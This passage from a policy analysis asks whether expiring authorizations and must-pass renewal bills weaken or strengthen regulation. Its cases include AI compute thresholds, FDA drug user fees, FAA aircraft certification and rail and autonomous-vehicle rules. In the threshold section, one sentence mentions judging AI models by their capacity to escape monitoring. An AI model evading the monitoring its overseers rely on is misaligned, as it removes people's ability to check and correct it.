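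Lauenroth considers these renewals valuable because they made the executive branch justify the power in public. By contrast, the 2001 and 2002 authorizations for the use of military force had no expiry dates. Lauenroth argues that this let Congress avoid a difficult question and let presidents keep the authority, and that sunsets would almost certainly have narrowed the 2001 authorization over time. That is a plausible guess, but Section 702 itself shows that a deadline can also produce a hurried extension.

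In all these surveillance cases, the government wanted the expiring power renewed, so it had to make concessions to the critics. With an expiring safety duty, the people who want protection would have to make the concessions. These cases are therefore a good argument for putting expiry dates on intrusive government powers, but a much weaker one for putting them on duties that protect the public.

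### A threshold that goes out of date

Scheduled revision seems well suited to AI laws whose technical thresholds go out of date. Some laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, use a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training to decide which models they cover. The number of operations is a convenient stand-in for a model's ability because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but the relation between the two keeps changing. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train when a law passes, and better methods halve that figure every year. Two years later, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations, and the law would no longer cover it.

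Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A law that relied only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss these models, whatever they could do. Because Kaplan said most and not all, Anthropic may still have models above the threshold, so the law could cover the company but leave out much of what it sells.

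Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the rules had already missed an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on the threshold. IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news story on the disclosure. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

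David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that the proposed lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about 100 times below the level of leading models, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He warned that it would burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison by showing that some leading models took less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ operations Sacks had in mind. The worry about small companies is still reasonable, because as computing gets cheaper, more of them will cross any fixed line, including some whose models are far from the most capable. A threshold can therefore miss capable models from efficient developers while covering weaker models from ordinary ones, so somebody needs the power to change it.

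### Does the whole law have to expire?

In *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, a Lawfare essay, Frazier (2025) argues that AI laws should have sunset clauses. Early rules may discourage newcomers and protect large companies that can afford to comply, and if the rules are permanent, the damage lasts. Frazier points out that an experiment, which is what legislators like to call such laws, needs a hypothesis, data and an analysis of the results, and that laws without an expiry date tend to stay in force whatever the results. Frazier wants states to set measurable goals, collect data and include sunsets that force a reassessment. The essay's model federal bill would also put a time limit on preemption, blocking state laws on AI development for three years unless Congress extended the block.

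This is a good argument for evaluation, but an expiry date doesn't ensure that anyone collects the evidence. A legislature can let a law run for five years, collect no data on it, and then renew or drop it for unrelated reasons. Frazier also praises SB 53 for requiring regular assessment of its definitions, and that requirement does not depend on the law's expiry.

A simpler way to update the threshold is for the statute to set 10²⁶ as the starting figure and let an agency change it by rule, within limits and after public comment. If the agency does nothing, the old number and the duties both remain in force. Reauthorizing the whole law to correct one number makes little sense because it puts every duty at risk.

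Adler and Walker's worry about old delegations applies less here, because a legislature that tells an agency to revise a threshold has foreseen the revision. Companies would still lobby the agency, probably hard, judging by the dispute between Anthropic and Sacks. The agency could also raise the threshold as easily as lower it unless the statute said otherwise.

An agency with this narrow power couldn't replace the measure. Kaplan argues for judging models by a combination of their final abilities, their capacity to escape monitoring and their part in developing new AI systems. Switching to that measure would probably need a new vote in the legislature, and so would a decision that the whole approach had failed. Scheduled revision is most useful for such major decisions, although a legislature can set a date to consider them without making the law expire.

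## Did five-yearly fee renewals weaken drug safety rules?

Drug regulation is a good place to test these arguments because part of it needs regular renewal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may be sold in the United States, and since 1992 Congress has let it collect user fees from drug companies for only five years at a time. The duty to prove that a drug is safe and effective is permanent. But Congress usually changes some of the permanent rules in the bill that renews the fees, and the companies negotiate part of the deal before Congress sees it.

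### How the cycle works

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees, and in return the FDA hires more reviewers and aims to finish most reviews within a set time. Patients also wanted faster decisions, and Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, name both patients and drug companies as the intended beneficiaries. In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug application, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median approval time is now 12 months, or 8 for drugs with priority. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2017), in *Speed, Safety, and Industry Funding*, credit the fees with faster approvals but note that Congress was not funding the agency adequately.

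The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) describes how the fees are renewed. About two years before they expire, the FDA holds public meetings and then negotiates with the industry. The two sides write a commitment letter, in which the FDA promises, for example, to finish most reviews of a certain type within ten months. After public comment, the letter goes to Congress. The next one is due by January 15, 2027. Congress then writes a bill to renew the fees. It has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, and it uses the same bill to deal with other drug issues. As early as 1997, a Senate adviser said the renewals had created a "five-year cycle" for reviewing the whole food and drug act, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA REFORM DEBATE MAY SPUR "MORE INFORMED" OVERSIGHT OF FDA BY CONGRESS*.

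Patients and consumer groups have a smaller part in the talks. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists more than 50 negotiating sessions with industry and three meetings with other groups between early November 2025 and January 9, 2026. In *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026) studied the minutes of the public meetings for three renewals and concluded that these meetings work mainly as listening sessions. For the 2022 renewal, 45 of the 54 participants they checked had financial, leadership or collaborative ties to the drug industry. The figure shows that few participants were independent of the industry, but because it combines all three kinds of tie, it doesn't show that these groups argued for what companies wanted.

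If Congress misses the renewal deadline, the FDA can't collect new fees. Companies still need its approval to sell a new drug, but the agency has less money to pay reviewers. According to Ziaks and colleagues, fees made up over 70 percent of the FDA's budget for human drugs in fiscal year 2025. The Congressional Research Service found that in the narrower program that reviews brand-name drugs, the share rose from 7 percent in 1993 to 75 percent in 2023. The president signed the last renewal on September 30, 2022, the day the old authority ran out. By then, the threat of a lapse had already hurt morale and hiring at the agency, according to PharmTech (2022).

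If the fees lapsed, the industry's products would be delayed and the regulator would lose staff, whereas a lapse in the earlier bargaining example freed companies from a duty. Both sides therefore badly want a renewal bill and will accept provisions they dislike, which gives anyone with an unrelated drug proposal a good reason to attach it to the bill.

### What changed at each renewal

The table lists the main changes to evidence and safety requirements in each renewal act and the letter that went with it.

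| Renewal | What became looser or faster | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | One good trial plus confirming evidence could be enough for approval; a new "fast track" for serious diseases; a ten-month goal for standard reviews, down from twelve; more freedom for companies to send doctors articles about unapproved uses | A public registry of trials for serious diseases; reports from companies on the studies they had promised to do after approval |
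| 2002 | Pilot programs for earlier and more frequent contact between reviewers and companies | Fees could pay for monitoring the safety of new drugs after approval |
| 2007 | Vouchers for faster review, as a reward for developing drugs for tropical diseases | Powers over drugs already on sale; publication of trial results; fewer waivers for outside advisers with financial conflicts |
| 2012 | A "breakthrough" designation based on early evidence; wider use of accelerated approval; an end to the 2007 limit on advisers' waivers | More control over foreign suppliers; a wider duty to warn of shortages |
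| 2017 | Plans to make more use of new trial designs and of data from ordinary medical care | Studies in children for some cancer drugs developed for adults |
| 2022 | More meetings with companies and more use of data from ordinary care | Little in the renewal itself; stricter rules on accelerated approval followed in December |

In *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022) reviewed the full text of every renewal act, along with the comments and minutes for the 2022 round. They concluded that most of the policy changes had favored industry by lowering standards, shortening reviews or giving companies a larger part in the FDA's decisions. The table broadly supports this conclusion. The 1997 and 2012 acts each weakened some rules, by the definition used here, because they let companies win approval with less evidence. But the number of changes is a poor measure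 of their importance, and a few of the 2007 provisions probably matter more than many of the others. A change that favors industry also doesn't necessarily harm the public, since faster approval can help patients who have no other treatment.

Companies have used the faster routes heavily. Since 1997 over a quarter of new drugs have had the fast-track designation, and since 2012 more than a fifth have had the breakthrough designation, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Approvals have also come to rest on fewer trials. A history by Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, cited in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026), found that the share of approvals supported by two pivotal trials (the main tests of whether a drug works) fell from about 81 percent in the mid-1990s to about 53 percent in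 2015–2017. Narayan and colleagues found that the average number of trials behind each approval then fell from 3.41 to 1.39 between 2016 and 2024. By 2024, about 69 percent of new drugs had only one.

The renewals are only one possible cause of the decline that Narayan and colleagues measured. Most of the decline came after Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016. That law was not a fee renewal, and it gave the FDA more freedom to accept a single trial, which the agency had already been doing in some cases. More of the new drugs may also be for rare diseases, where a company may struggle to find enough patients for two large trials. Narayan and colleagues say their study can't determine whether changes in law caused the decline.

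A stricter rule left out of the 2022 fee renewal became law three months later. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumor, if the company later confirms the benefit. Some companies took years to do so. The House passed a renewal bill with stronger rules on these confirming trials and on the diversity of trial participants, and Doctors for America, a physicians' group, campaigned for them. In September, Congress left out most of these changes and attached the fees to a stopgap funding bill. In December, it passed a separate law that let the FDA require a confirming trial to be under way before approval. That reform still needed a must-pass bill, and it passed with the government's annual funding rather than with a fee renewal.

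### The safety powers of 2007

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An earlier trial had pointed to heart problems in 2000, but the FDA and Merck didn't agree on a new label until April 2002. At the time, once a drug was on sale, the FDA had few options between asking the company for a study or a stronger warning and starting the slow process of forcing the drug off the market.

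Some critics blamed the fee system for such failures. In Consumer Reports' *PDUFA IV*, the consumer group argued that the law had put money into faster approvals without a matching increase in safety work. It saw the 2007 renewal as an opportunity to correct this. Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act that September, days before the fees expired. The act renewed the fees and gave the FDA several permanent powers:

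- The FDA can order a company to study a serious risk after approval. It must first find that side-effect reports and its own monitoring system won't answer the question.
- It can order a change to a drug's label when new safety information appears. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it objects, and a short period of talks follows before any order.
- It can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which may be as simple as a leaflet for patients or as strict as a limit on who may prescribe the drug.
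- It can fine companies that ignore these orders, up to $10 million in one proceeding for a continuing violation.

The act also required the FDA to build the monitoring system, now called Sentinel, which searches medical and insurance records for signs of harm. The system was to cover 100 million patients by 2012. The act required companies to publish the results of many more trials, and it let the FDA spend fee money on more of its work on drugs after approval, including the new risk strategies.

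This is the best counterexample to the idea that renewals mainly help industry. The companies needed the fees, so supporters of stricter rules could add those rules to a bill that the industry was reluctant to block. The new powers also had no expiry date of their own, and Congress has kept them through three more renewals.

The Vioxx scandal was a major cause of the drug safety reforms in the 2007 renewal, as Snowden's disclosures were of the surveillance reform of 2015. Without the scandal, the 2007 renewal might have looked more like the one in 2002. The effect of the renewal deadline is harder to judge. It gave reformers a bill that had to pass, but that bill came three years after Vioxx was withdrawn, and Congress might have acted sooner if it had not had a convenient bill to wait for.

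The FDA has used some of the powers more than others. In fiscal year 2015, 89 percent of the studies it had required under the act were on schedule, according to FDA staff quoted by The People's Pharmacy, but the agency had never fined a company for failing to follow up. It did less to enforce the deadline for publishing trial results. By 2021 it had sent only four notices to companies that missed the deadline and had collected no fines, Narayan and colleagues write. Companies and their allies still felt a difference. In *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, a Heritage Foundation report, Kronquist (2011) complained that reviews had become unpredictable and inefficient since the 2007 renewal and urged Congress to use the next renewal to fix this. The 2012 act created faster routes to approval but left the main safety powers in place.

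### Approvals just before the deadline

A regulator with a deadline may approve a drug before it has fully assessed the risks. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in a March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its review deadline with drugs it approved at other times, looking at what happened after the drugs went on sale. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the deadlines sped up approvals but that many drugs were approved "right up against the deadline", which might have unintended effects on safety.

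In the original results, 14 percent of the drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe safety problem (a withdrawal or a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest), compared with 3 percent of the others. The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's own records. The corrected figures, for 1993 to 2005, were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

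The correction reduced the ratio from almost five to about three, while the gap stayed near ten percentage points. The percentages work out to roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With numbers this small, a few more mistakes could change the ratio a lot.

Carpenter and three other colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with data covering a longer period. They found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines and that these drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also matched drugs with similar characteristics to make the comparison fairer. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush mostly harmed the last stage of a review, when officials settle the label and plan how to manage the drug's risks. Carpenter and colleagues added that deadlines could still do more good than harm if patients gain enough from getting drugs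 sooner.

Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had challenged the first study, also helped write a reply to the second. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argues that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. The objection about confounding is serious because a drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review, get approved near the deadline, and then cause harm because it was risky all along. Matching helps only with differences that researchers can measure. Together, the studies make it plausible that deadlines caused some safety problems, but they don't establish how many.

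The commitment letters set the review deadlines, and renewals have both shortened and lengthened them. The 1997 letter cut the goal for standard reviews from twelve months to ten. The 2012 letter gave reviewers of the most novel drugs about two more months by starting the review period after the FDA had accepted the application for review. If hurried reviews cause harm, the 1997 change probably made drugs less safe and the 2012 change probably made them safer.

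### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's current authority to collect fees ends on September 30, 2027. The agency began preparing for the renewal with a public meeting in July 2025, when its commissioner, Marty Makary, suggested lower fees (RAPS, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*). Negotiations with the industry started in November, and the FDA proposed using fees to reward companies for developing drugs in the United States. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants 'America First' on the table* (2025) predicted that the White House or Congress would be tempted to use the must-pass bill as leverage.

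Companies also had a say in how the FDA would monitor drugs already on sale. The talks covered money for Sentinel and the test the FDA applies before it can order a new safety study. At a meeting in January 2026, five FDA officials worked on the draft terms with six people from drug companies and trade associations, according to the minutes in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026). The participant list included no patient or consumer group. The industry has an interest in these terms because it pays the fees and would have to carry out the studies.

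The talks ended in May 2026, and the FDA published the proposed letter on August 14. It would let the agency extend a review deadline once, at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The FDA would also give companies its comments on a drug's label one to two months before the deadline, according to the Chamber of Commerce. Both changes could ease the last-minute rush that worried Carpenter and colleagues, although companies may like the earlier label comments simply because they make approval more predictable. The letter otherwise keeps the existing review times, and it makes several pilot programs standard practice, according to a summary by BIO (2026), the biotechnology trade association.

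Congress can still change the terms or add other provisions. After the November midterm elections, a top FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

Medical devices have a separate fee program that expires on the same day. It covers devices that use AI, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. During the talks, the FDA said it had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, over 250 of them in fiscal year 2025, and needed more capacity to keep up. According to later FDA minutes, patient and consumer groups raised the same concern about complex AI devices in February 2026. They also asked for more openness about the quality of the data that companies submit.

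The FDA and the device industry have agreed on a draft letter that aims for more consistent reviews instead of faster ones, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency*. DiAngelo's *At MDUFA VI meeting, FDA revealed fee updates, program changes* describes targeted changes to fees and existing programs, with no major new initiatives. This suggests that the current system will continue for AI-enabled devices, and that the main question will still be whether the FDA has enough expert staff. Consumer groups had also worried about funding for monitoring devices after sale. During the talks, one advocate, Zuckerman, told MedTech Dive that "Industry is happy. FDA is happy."

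Congress could still use the device bill to change the rules for AI. It made one such change in the separate law of December 2022, which lets a company get advance approval for a list of planned updates to a device and then make them without applying again. This suits AI software, which developers often retrain, but the safety of the updates depends on how carefully the FDA checks the plan.

### Fee dependence and the renewal date

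Mitchell and colleagues give three reasons the industry may have an advantage: the FDA depends on industry money, each renewal is urgent, and companies are guaranteed a place in the negotiations. Only the urgency comes directly from the expiry date. Congress could make the fees permanent and the FDA would depend on them just as much, or it could pay for drug reviews with taxes and still make the program expire every five years.

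The FDA has to meet the goals it agreed to with the companies that fund it, and reviewers would feel that pressure even if the fees never expired. Any harm from rushed approvals therefore comes mostly from exchanging fees for faster reviews, rather than from the renewals. David Kessler, the FDA commissioner who helped create the fees, told POGO for *FDA Depends on Industry Funding* that "on balance, the FDA is stronger" because of them, but also warned of subtle biases. The fees also carry a budget risk in any year, whether or not a renewal is due. The FDA may collect them only if Congress's own funding for the agency stays above a minimum, and ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for U.S. Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) warned that budget cuts could force the agency to return them.

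The FDA's dependence on fees also doesn't explain why some renewals favored the industry more than others. Fees covered about half the cost of new drug reviews in 2008, so the agency already relied heavily on them when Congress gave it new safety powers in 2007. If dependence decided the outcome, the 2007 renewal should have favored the industry more than the 1997 renewal did, because fees covered a much smaller share in 1997.

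The fees' expiry date guarantees a renewal bill every five years and brings the companies back to renegotiate their terms, as they did when the standard review goal fell to ten months. But Congress loosened evidence rules in the Cures Act and tightened them in the December 2022 law, both without a fee deadline, so it could probably have made many of the other changes in some other bill. Comparing these fees with the FDA's permanent ones, such as those on tobacco companies, would better test whether the expiry date matters. Even that comparison would be imperfect, since a tobacco company with products already on sale needs quick reviews less than a drug company waiting to launch a new medicine.

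## What have transport renewals done to safety rules?

As with drug fees, transport funding expires but most safety rules are permanent. The bill that renews the funding often rewrites some of those rules. If an aviation renewal fails, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't collect most ticket taxes or pay for some of its work. When that happened for two weeks in the summer of 2011, the agency sent nearly 4,000 employees home, but air traffic controllers kept working and aircraft still had to meet every safety standard. A lapse therefore does little for a company that wants a weaker rule, though the company may gain a lot by getting that change into a renewal bill that everyone else wants to pass.

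### How manufacturers help certify their own aircraft

A manufacturer can't deliver a new type of airliner until the FAA certifies that the design meets federal safety standards. The agency has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it lets private individuals and companies do some of the checking on its behalf. For decades it appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of the manufacturer, who answered to the FAA for this work.

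In 2005, at Congress's direction, the FAA set up the Organization Designation Authorization program. It lets a unit inside a company do much of the detailed work of checking whether that company complies with the standards, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Congress gave Boeing its power* (2019). Boeing pays the people in its unit and, under the 2005 system, chose them. They know the design better than an outside inspector could, but they work for a company that loses money when certification runs late. The Transportation Department's inspector general had raised concerns for years about how well the FAA supervised such units.

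The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without pilot input. AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019) notes that Boeing made the software more aggressive late in development and apparently never submitted the changes to the FAA.

### The 2018 renewal

President Trump signed the FAA Reauthorization Act on October 5, 2018, nineteen months after the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia 24 days after the signing, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The 2018 act can't have caused the MAX's approval, because the aircraft was already in service, though some accounts conflate these events.

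The act did make delegation harder to limit. Until then, the FAA could decide how much certification work to hand over. Under the new law, it had to "delegate fully" every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual. It could take a function back only if an inspection or investigation after the delegation showed that safety and the public interest required it. AirInsight describes this as the end of the agency's choice over whether to delegate. That slightly overstates the change, since the FAA still had to approve the manual, but an official who distrusted a company's unit now had to build a case before taking work away from it.

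The New York Times reported in October 2019 how this language got into the bill. According to a summary of the newspaper's findings in International Business Times' *Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, Boeing helped write a report that congressional aides consulted while drafting the law. The company argued that FAA inefficiency made it harder to compete with Airbus. It also lobbied Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, where Boeing builds most of its airliners, to introduce language requiring the FAA to give up control of many parts of the process.

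This is stronger evidence of industry influence than a list of donations, because the legal text changed in the direction Boeing wanted and the reporting links the company to both the drafters' source material and a particular senator. But Congress might have passed something similar anyway. Lawmakers had been encouraging delegation since at least the early 2000s, and other manufacturers also wanted faster certification.

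The renewal gave Boeing its opportunity. The previous long-term law had run out in 2015, and Congress had kept the FAA going with short extensions. Airports, airlines and the agency wanted a multiyear bill, and the Senate passed this one by 93 to 6. Few senators were likely to vote against five years of aviation funding because of some paragraphs on delegation, and no recent disaster had drawn the public's attention to them. If the Lion Air crash had happened a month earlier, those paragraphs would probably have been much harder to pass.

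The same act tightened other rules. It raised the minimum rest period for flight attendants to ten hours, required the FAA to set a minimum size for airline seats, and sharply narrowed an exemption for hobby drones. These provisions also had organized supporters, since flight attendants have a union and the drone exemption had made enforcement difficult.

### Certification after the crashes

Congress changed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects for its certification unit. The FAA also can't delegate decisions about a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Failure to check those assumptions was central to the flawed approval of MCAS. The act also prohibits managers from interfering with employees who do certification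 work for the government.

The crashes supplied the leverage for this reform. The FAA's authorization ran until 2023, so no renewal was due, and Congress attached the act to the government's annual spending bill. Cantwell helped write the act. A year later, she chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, whose Democratic staff published the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) as part of the committee's oversight of how the FAA was carrying out the reform. Campaign money alone does not easily explain why a senator whom Boeing had lobbied in 2018 was supervising that work.

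From December 27, 2022, the 2020 act barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner design unless its cockpit had a modern alerting system, one that sorts warnings by urgency and helps the crew decide what to deal with first. The deadline affected Boeing because the 737's cockpit is based on a 1960s design and lacks such a system. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the MAX discusses the alerting system under the heading "Exceptions to the Rule", in its account of how regulators treat changes to an older design. Congress gave manufacturers two years partly because Boeing expected to finish certifying two more versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, within that time.

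Boeing didn't finish in time and asked Congress for an exemption. It argued that pilots who move between versions of the same aircraft are safer with matching cockpits, and its chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of people killed in the crashes opposed any exemption. Congress left it out of the annual defense bill but put it in the year-end spending bill, which the president signed on December 29, two days after the deadline. The law exempted the two versions from the alerting requirement. In return, Boeing had to add a further check on the angle-of-attack readings that had wrongly triggered MCAS, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must also make these changes to MAX aircraft already in service.

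By the definition used here, the 2022 law weakened a safety rule, because the rule then covered fewer products. The law may still have made flying safer on balance, since the original requirement would not have changed the hundreds of MAXs already carrying passengers. Boeing's leverage came from the cockpit deadline and the threat to cancel an aircraft that airlines had ordered and workers expected to build, rather than from the FAA's renewal, which was still nine months away.

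### The 1,500-hour rule

Pilot training shows how a safety rule can survive repeated renewals even when an industry dislikes it. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Investigators found that the captain responded wrongly to a stall warning. At the time, a copilot could join an airline with about 250 hours of flying experience.

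Congress responded in August 2010 with the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act. The law extended the FAA's funding authority for two months and required every airline pilot to hold the license that previously only captains had needed, which normally takes 1,500 flight hours. The FAA's 2013 rule set lower totals for some well-trained groups, such as 750 hours for military pilots and 1,000 for graduates of certain university aviation programs. The crash created demand for the license requirement, and the funding authority's approaching expiry gave Congress a bill to put it in. Unlike the funding extension, the requirement has no expiry date.

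Regional airlines, which hire many new pilots, have since tried to loosen the 1,500-hour requirement. They say it makes training slower and more expensive and has contributed to a pilot shortage that caused small cities to lose flights. In 2017 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a change that would have let other kinds of training count toward the total, but Congress left it out of the 2018 renewal. A similar dispute held up the Senate's next renewal bill for months in 2023. House members voted to remove a provision from their own bill that would have let pilots count more simulator hours. The final act of May 2024 kept the 1,500-hour requirement, but it also extended a ban on most safety rules to protect passengers on private spaceflights.

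The rule's most visible defenders were the families of the people who died on the Colgan flight. They organized soon after the crash and kept coming to Washington for more than a decade, meeting members of Congress in person before each renewal. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, provided permanent staff and technical expertise. Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate Democratic leader during both renewals, also supported the families. Aviation bills normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so a party leader who opposed a change to the pilot rule could endanger the whole bill if it included that change.

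Olson's account of why large groups fail to organize doesn't fit this case well, because the defenders were a small group with a strong interest in the rule. The families had a personal reason to stay involved that most beneficiaries of a safety rule lack. The union had an economic reason, since a rule that makes it slower to become an airline pilot also limits competition for existing pilots' jobs, much as Stigler argued about occupational licensing.

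The rule's survival therefore doesn't prove that it makes flying safer. Airlines often point out that both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 hours, so the requirement wouldn't have kept either out of the cockpit. Supporters answer that deaths on US airlines became very rare after 2009. But Congress and the FAA also changed the rules on fatigue and stall training in those years, and the effects are hard to separate.

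The legal default probably helped defenders of the 1,500-hour rule at least as much as their persistence did. The rule was permanent, so they only needed to keep a change out of the bill. The airlines failed to change the rule both times, even though they had a must-pass bill available.

### The deadline for train control

In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal in the Chatsworth neighborhood of Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been sending text messages. Congress was already working on a bill to renew federal rail safety programs, whose authorization had run out ten years earlier, and it passed the bill within weeks. The new law gave railroads until December 31, 2015, to install positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or the most poisonous chemicals. The system stops a train automatically if the crew misses a signal or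 goes too fast.

By 2015, most railroads were going to miss the deadline. The technology had to work across the equipment of dozens of companies, railroads had trouble getting radio frequencies and permission to put up antennas, and some commuter lines lacked money. But the railroads had also spent years asking for more time, and a company that expects Congress to move a deadline has less reason to spend heavily to meet it.

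That September, the large freight railroads told senators that they would stop carrying the poisonous chemicals and bar passenger trains from the affected tracks before the deadline, rather than break the law by operating without the system. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, runs most of its routes outside the Northeast on freight companies' tracks. Water utilities need chlorine and farmers need ammonia, and both travel by rail, so chemical companies and farm groups joined the campaign for a delay.

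In October 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, as the railroads had asked, in a bill that also extended highway and transit programs for about three weeks. Railroads that had installed all the equipment and met other conditions could have up to two more years. The railroads had the system working on all the required lines by the last days of 2020.

In the earlier bargaining example, industry gained power because a lapse would free it from a duty. Here the duty was about to take full effect, and the railroads gained power because obeying it would have meant shutting down trains that many people depended on, which would have hurt the public sooner than it hurt the railroads. The train-control deadline therefore forced legislators who cared about safety to choose between a shutdown and a delay. The highway extension was only a convenient bill for passing the delay, and its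 own expiry date gave the railroads little additional power.

In December 2017, an Amtrak train took a curve near DuPont, Washington, at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing three passengers. Federal investigators concluded that positive train control would have prevented the accident. The 2015 extension did not necessarily cause it, since refusing the extension might have suspended service without getting the equipment installed any sooner. A better schedule would have set binding intermediate targets in 2008, when the railroads still had seven years to comply. Congress added more such targets only when it granted the extension.

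### Self-driving vehicles in the 2026 bills

The law that authorizes highway, transit and rail programs was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and makers of self-driving vehicles hoped to use its renewal to get national rules. The proposals in Congress included preempting state rules and allowing more exemptions, which let a company sell vehicles that don't meet a particular federal standard. They also included using safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

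Rules for driverless trucks made the most progress. In May 2026, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved a five-year, $580 billion renewal called the BUILD America 250 Act. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains the bill's section on driverless trucks, though despite the paper's title, only the committee had passed the bill, not the full House. The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a national standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that their trucks perform at least as safely as trucks with human drivers.

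The bill also has some strict requirements. A human operator would have to be on board any truck carrying hazardous materials that require warning signs, and any vehicle, such as a school bus, that carries mainly children. Remote truck supervisors would need to be in the United States and hold a commercial license, and their monitoring time would count toward the legal limits on driving hours. The department couldn't exempt driverless trucks from inspection rules.

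Under the bill, the existing federal preemption of state truck-safety rules also applies to driverless trucks. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* says this could displace at least some state and local regulation. If preemption applied before the department finished its standard, the public could lose state protections up to two years before a federal standard replaced them, or longer if the department ran late.

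*Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*, from Rep. Fong's office, says that the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the technology trade group TechNet, and the driverless-truck companies Aurora and Kodiak AI supported provisions that became part of the bill. One provision would let a disabled truck use a flashing beacon on its cab in place of the warning triangles that a driver puts on the road. Marquette (2026), in *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking*, reported that large trucking companies welcomed the new framework but an advocate for smaller operators objected. A national standard may suit a company that can afford to produce a detailed safety case better than it suits an owner with two trucks.

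Car rules fall under a different committee, House Energy and Commerce, and proved more divisive. Many federal vehicle standards assume a human driver, so a company generally needs an exemption to sell a car without a steering wheel. The law allows each manufacturer only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) says manufacturers have long seen the exemption process as an obstacle. A draft bill from the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, would have raised the cap to 90,000, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. That would be enough for manufacturers to run commercial fleets under the exemption, not just experiments.

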